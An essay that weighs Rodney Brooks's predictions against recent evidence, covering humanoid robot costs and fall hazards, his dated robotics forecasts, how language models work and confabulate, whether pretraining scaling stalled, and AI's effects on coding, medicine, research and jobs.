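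Many enthusiasts expect humanoids to become very cheap as production grows, as computer chips did. Brooks thinks they can't, because a motor that lifts a given weight needs a certain mass and energy. In January 2025 he allowed that engineers might halve the size of a robot's motors once, but "certainly" not twice. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, he accepts a larger drop, saying prices might fall to a quarter, which is two halvings. Agility expects its hourly cost to fall by roughly the same proportion, to $2 or $3. That cost also depends on how long the robots last and how many hours they work, so it could fall a lot even if the motors don't change.

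Brooks is probably right about the physics, but humanoids may already be cheap enough for factories. Global Times reports that AgiBot took in about $300 million and shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so the average price was at most about $31,000. A full-time worker at $30 an hour costs about twice that in a year. If these robots could do a worker's job, factories would be buying them at today's prices.

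### Standing next to a walking robot

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-sized walking humanoid. Human legs are springy and store energy from one step to the next, but most humanoids have stiff legs and use powerful motors to pump in energy very quickly when they stumble. If the correction fails, that energy goes into fast-moving metal limbs. Brooks has had near misses with his own robots and was once much too close to a Digit when it fell.

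Small humanoids feel safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, has eight times the mass, and Brooks concludes that it needs eight times the energy. This understates the problem for a simple fall, because the robot also falls from twice the height and so hits the ground with 16 times the energy.

Industrial robots have a red safety button that cuts power to the motors, but a balancing robot that loses power may fall on whoever pressed the button. For its Baxter robot, Rethink designed a circuit that used the current from the unpowered motors as a brake, so the arms came down slowly. Brooks says nobody has yet invented an equivalent for legs.

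A commenter who appeared to work for Agility replied to the essay that factories already keep many industrial robots in cells, physically separated from workers, and that humanoids could work the same way. Work was under way to extend the industrial safety standards to humanoids. The commenter called a plan to have a Digit that could safely leave its cell within 24 months, or by late 2027, "conservative". Brooks answered, "All future timelines are conservative until they are not."

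The robots now appearing in parks and shops do operate close to the public. Yang notes strong demand for small models in entertainment, which fits Brooks's view that makers are avoiding the danger by building lighter robots. But light robots can't support an elderly person who is about to fall, and elder care is one of the main arguments for giving robots a human shape.

### The dated predictions

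Brooks's 2018 list did not mention humanoids. It named things that a robot of any shape might do.

| Event | Brooks's date | His comment in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Suction grippers much better, jointed hands very slow to improve |
| A robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No demonstration by a suitable robot that can handle even one step |
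| A robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | No general-purpose solution in sight |
| A robot that carries a package from the vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory demonstration NET 2025, deployment NET 2028 | Nothing demonstrated, and deployment unlikely this decade |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | None |
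| A robot with any real idea of its own existence, or a six-year-old's understanding of humans | NIML | None |

The NET ("no earlier than") dates for the two early demonstrations have passed without being proved wrong. In January 2025 Brooks thought well-funded startups might soon demonstrate home navigation, but a year later he admitted he had expected more progress on most of these problems. By July 2026 he had also settled both NET 2028 predictions.

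Brooks's grade for home navigation depends partly on his decision not to count small four-legged robots. He excludes them because they are unsafe around children and cannot do anything useful once they arrive, but his 2018 prediction was only about whether a robot could get around the house. A better objection, which he makes in the same scorecard, is that four-legged robots still slip and can't open an unfamiliar door.

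Brooks wrote in January 2026 that every company's plan for humanoid robots in the home relied on a person operating the robot remotely. This is a bigger problem than remote assistance for taxis, because a teleoperated robot needs one person's full attention for as long as it works, while Waymo has about one agent on duty for every 43 cars. The operator may live where wages are lower, and the recordings may help train the robot, but the household still pays for the operator's labour.

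Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Gunn (2026), in *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 units by 2030, JPMorgan says*, reports that JPMorgan, which is optimistic about humanoids, forecasts 300,000 to 400,000 made in the United States. IDC expects annual shipments of just over 510,000 worldwide. At that rate, supplying those households would take about 25 years, even if every robot went to them.

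Brooks expects plenty of "humanoid robots" by 2040, but with wheels instead of feet, one to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups instead of hands. The robot that Galbot installed at CATL already has two arms and wheels. *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company Humanoid claims 34,000 advance orders and that Bosch will build its wheeled robots. If such machines succeed, both Brooks and the companies selling them as humanoids could claim to have been right.

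## Large language models and generative AI

Two predictions on Brooks's 2018 list now depend on large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind ChatGPT, although the list does not mention them. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He also predicted a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into recognisable patterns, with a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025.

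In January 2024 Brooks named LLMs as the next big thing. He had said in 2018 that someone would already be working on it and papers would already exist. The key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, had appeared in June 2017, and ChatGPT took off in 2023. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes him admitting that he had not known what the next big thing would be. As late as January 2023 he had thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols.

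Brooks's date was good, but LLMs are still deep learning. He explained in January 2026 that they are the same sort of network with many more layers. Read literally, the prediction stays open until the end of 2027. A better candidate seems unlikely by then, since Brooks also predicts that no clear successor to today's artificial neurons will emerge by 2036.

Brooks judged his prediction about a conversational agent more harshly. In January 2024 he gave it half marks, because ChatGPT could hold a spoken conversation but had no memory beyond the current one. Two years later he wrote, "I was too optimistic." Yet OpenAI began testing memory across conversations in February 2024, and from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on a user's past chats. The software saves notes, retrieves old text and adds it to the model's input, but the network itself does not change. Brooks wants a memory of episodes, probably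 continuous updating of the model, and an agent that talks as if it understands human emotions and expectations, though his 2018 prediction required only long-term context. A stricter definition protected his forecast on driverless taxis, but here it led him to mark down a prediction he could reasonably have marked correct.

### Picking the next word

An LLM works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on most of the text on the web and on digitised books, adjusting hundreds of billions of numerical weights until it is good at choosing a likely next token. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process, with a little randomness in each choice. Brooks uses the word "miraculously" for the result because nobody really understands why the method works so well.

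He illustrates it with the diagram from the 2017 paper, which describes a translation system. The encoder, on the left, reads the original sentence, and the decoder uses the encoder's output to write the translation. In Brooks's description, a user's question goes into the encoder and stays there unchanged. But most current chatbots have no separate encoder. The question and answer form one sequence, and each new token can draw on everything before it. Vocabularies have also grown. Brooks writes of "some tens of thousands" of tokens, while OpenAI's *gpt oss* lists 201,088 for a model anyone can download. These differences don't affect his main point, since the model still produces one token at a time.

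Brooks's description of language models fits reasoning models less well. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and announced o3 twelve days before the 2025 scorecard. These models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to correct answers. Brooks says that a pass through the network involves "no search, no iteration". That is true of a single pass, but over thousands of tokens a model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. The training has also favoured tokens that help to solve problems, so the next token is no longer just the one most likely to appear in human text.

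Brooks infers that LLMs are often "essentially looking up the question in the weights", perhaps merging similar questions and their answers. He also infers that people mistake this performance for competence.

Chatbots may produce many answers by looking things up, but they can't produce an answer that way if nobody has written it down. In November 2026, mathematicians at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that they had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, and it determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The training data contained no proof to look up, though Claude's proof may combine known techniques,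 as most human mathematics does. Because people took part, the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

### Confabulation

Brooks also argues that we can't trust a system that only picks likely words. Some of its output is excellent and some is confabulation, his word for what most people call hallucination, and a reader can't tell in advance how much of each there will be. He learned this when he first used ChatGPT, to adapt a compiler to Apple's M1 chips. It gave him detailed instructions for calling library functions with plausible names that did not exist.

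Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures a version of this problem with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The test's "hallucination rate" is based only on the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

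These figures are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer, not among all its answers. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines 12 times, while a rate of 4% means it gives about one wrong answer.

Brooks was right that confabulation would persist. One of the strongest models available still guesses more often than not when it doesn't have the answer. But he blamed the way the models produce text, one token at a time. All these models work that way, yet their confabulation rates differ nearly fifteenfold, which suggests that confabulation depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

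### Did scaling fail?

Brooks mocked the industry's usual remedy of building bigger models and feeding them more data. He wrote that researchers had seen performance improve greatly when they went from "smallish to largish networks" and assumed that the next increase would do the same. He thought this was "probably not the case" and cited a Wall Street Journal story.

Brooks had good grounds for this. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's own figures now support this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports how well the company's models predict text they have not seen. He wants AI companies to use this measure in shared safety standards.

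The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower values are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

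Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that there was little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Brooks was therefore right about OpenAI's pretraining when he wrote, and for about a year afterwards.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, getting from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. A month before the acceleration, Brooks had written that more training "doesn't make things better necessarily".

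The new rate may be unreliable or temporary. OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once, in which case the pace should slow once the company has caught up. Even then, scaling would have been delayed rather than exhausted. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone* attributes the pause to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn computation into performance. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls.

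The capability gains during the flat years weaken Brooks's argument more. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on a capability index as 127 and 149, and credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. OpenAI scaled up that stage of training too, using ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, according to Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends* (2025).

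Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

Better data also helped. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the ratio between these gains may not hold for the largest models. Brooks was right that a bigger network isn't enough, but companies had other ways to improve their models.

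### Boxing the models in

Brooks expected the useful progress to come from mechanisms outside the network. In January 2025 he wrote that "more serious academics" were constraining LLMs with such mechanisms, many of which looked like older kinds of AI. From this he predicted that, in the decade to 2036, the competition would be over these mechanisms, and that models that could explain which data led to an answer would be key to avoiding "annoying/dangerous/stupid" uses.

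Coding tools are Brooks's best example, and he praised their progress in January 2026. His trouble with the M1 chip shows why they work. The linker, a conventional program that joins pieces of code, immediately rejected the functions ChatGPT had invented. Brooks had to take the error back to ChatGPT, whereas a coding agent can run the linker, read the error and try again. Proof checkers such as Lean do the same for mathematics. People can believe the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without trusting Claude, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

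These successes only partly support him. Raschka credits pretraining with giving a model knowledge, later training with letting it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, or "harness", with letting it apply that knowledge. The later training often uses the same kind of checks, rewarding the model when its code passes tests or its answer is correct, so the checks improve the model as well as box it in. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about LLMs, felt that in November 2025 small improvements in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had suddenly made much harder coding problems solvable.

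The method also needs a reliable way to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. A compiler can reject a call to a function that doesn't exist, and a database search can show that a chatbot made up a court case, but neither can judge whether a legal argument is wise. Brooks's requirement that models explain their answers has mattered less so far, since coding tools became useful without giving supporting links or tracing their answers to training data. He welcomes the links that Google's Gemini now gives, though they lead to pages that support an answer, not to the training data that produced it.

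### Capability and employment

In January 2025 Brooks wrote that AI was "not on the verge of" replacing white-collar workers, eliminating coding as a job, revolutionising medicine or replacing scientists, though he accepted that people's tasks might change. He had heard similar predictions before. When IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the company hoped to add speech recognition to a physician's assistant within 18 months. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better within five years.

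"Not on the verge" can mean that AI can't do the work or that people won't lose their jobs, and the evidence for these two claims has diverged. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Such a large, rapid increase is hard to reconcile with Brooks's confidence about the limits of what AI could do.

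Epoch AI applied a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against what it expects of employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. They reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. The results of the two tests may differ so much because a client can accept a freelance project without needing the freelancer to decide what is worth doing.

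Coding has changed the most. In September 2026 Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. The company's engineers increasingly direct and review the work. They still have jobs even though typing code is close to disappearing as a task there, which fits what Brooks wrote about tasks shifting. But this shift is enormous, and a prediction of some shift would have surprised few people.

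Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and generalist physicians asked questions and ordered tests in simulated cases. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. Brooks had mocked the idea that an LLM could diagnose "like a doctor" as magical thinking, but this evidence suggests that it can diagnose better than a generalist physician, at least in simulated cases. The study did not test physical examination, treatment or responsibility for a patient.

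AI is also doing a growing part of scientists' work. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI says its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The speed-up estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks, and it is little evidence about sciences that need laboratories.

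Brooks appears to have been more accurate about employment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to July 2025 to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. This is bad for beginners but does not mean the occupation is ending. The records stop before the improvement that Willison noticed. The journalist Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in September 2025 that American radiology training programmes were offering a record number of places, nine years after Hinton's advice.

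### Four clocks

To explain this gap, Brooks argues in an August 2026 essay that research, hype, deployment and economic change move at different speeds, and that people go wrong when they jump from one to another. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, after which major improvements may come every six months. Hype moves faster still. In mid-2025 Brooks saw no advertisements for AI agents on San Francisco's buses, and a year later almost every AI advertisement on them was for agents.

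Brooks says deployment is much slower. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991. Every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Companies wait to see how new software works for others, and many don't want to change how they do business. Economic change takes even longer. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a record intake of radiologists can therefore happen in the same period.

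Linux is a poor guide to the growth of AI, which over a billion people already use even though ChatGPT is only four years old. Organisations had to install Linux and rebuild their systems around it, whereas anyone with a phone could open a chatbot. Brooks himself says that copies of software cost nothing and can run on existing machines.

Brooks could fairly answthat using a chatbot is different from rebuilding a business around one, and user numbers do not show how many companies have done the latter. But Anthropic changed how it produces nearly all its code in about two years, far less than the twenty years he allows for software to spread. An AI company is unusually willing to adopt its own product, so hospitals and law firms will probably take longer.

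Research may be speeding up as well. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027, and METR's estimate suggests that AI is already helping to build its successors. Linux and the other technologies in Brooks's essay could not do research on their own replacements, so their history is weak evidence of how fast AI will improve.
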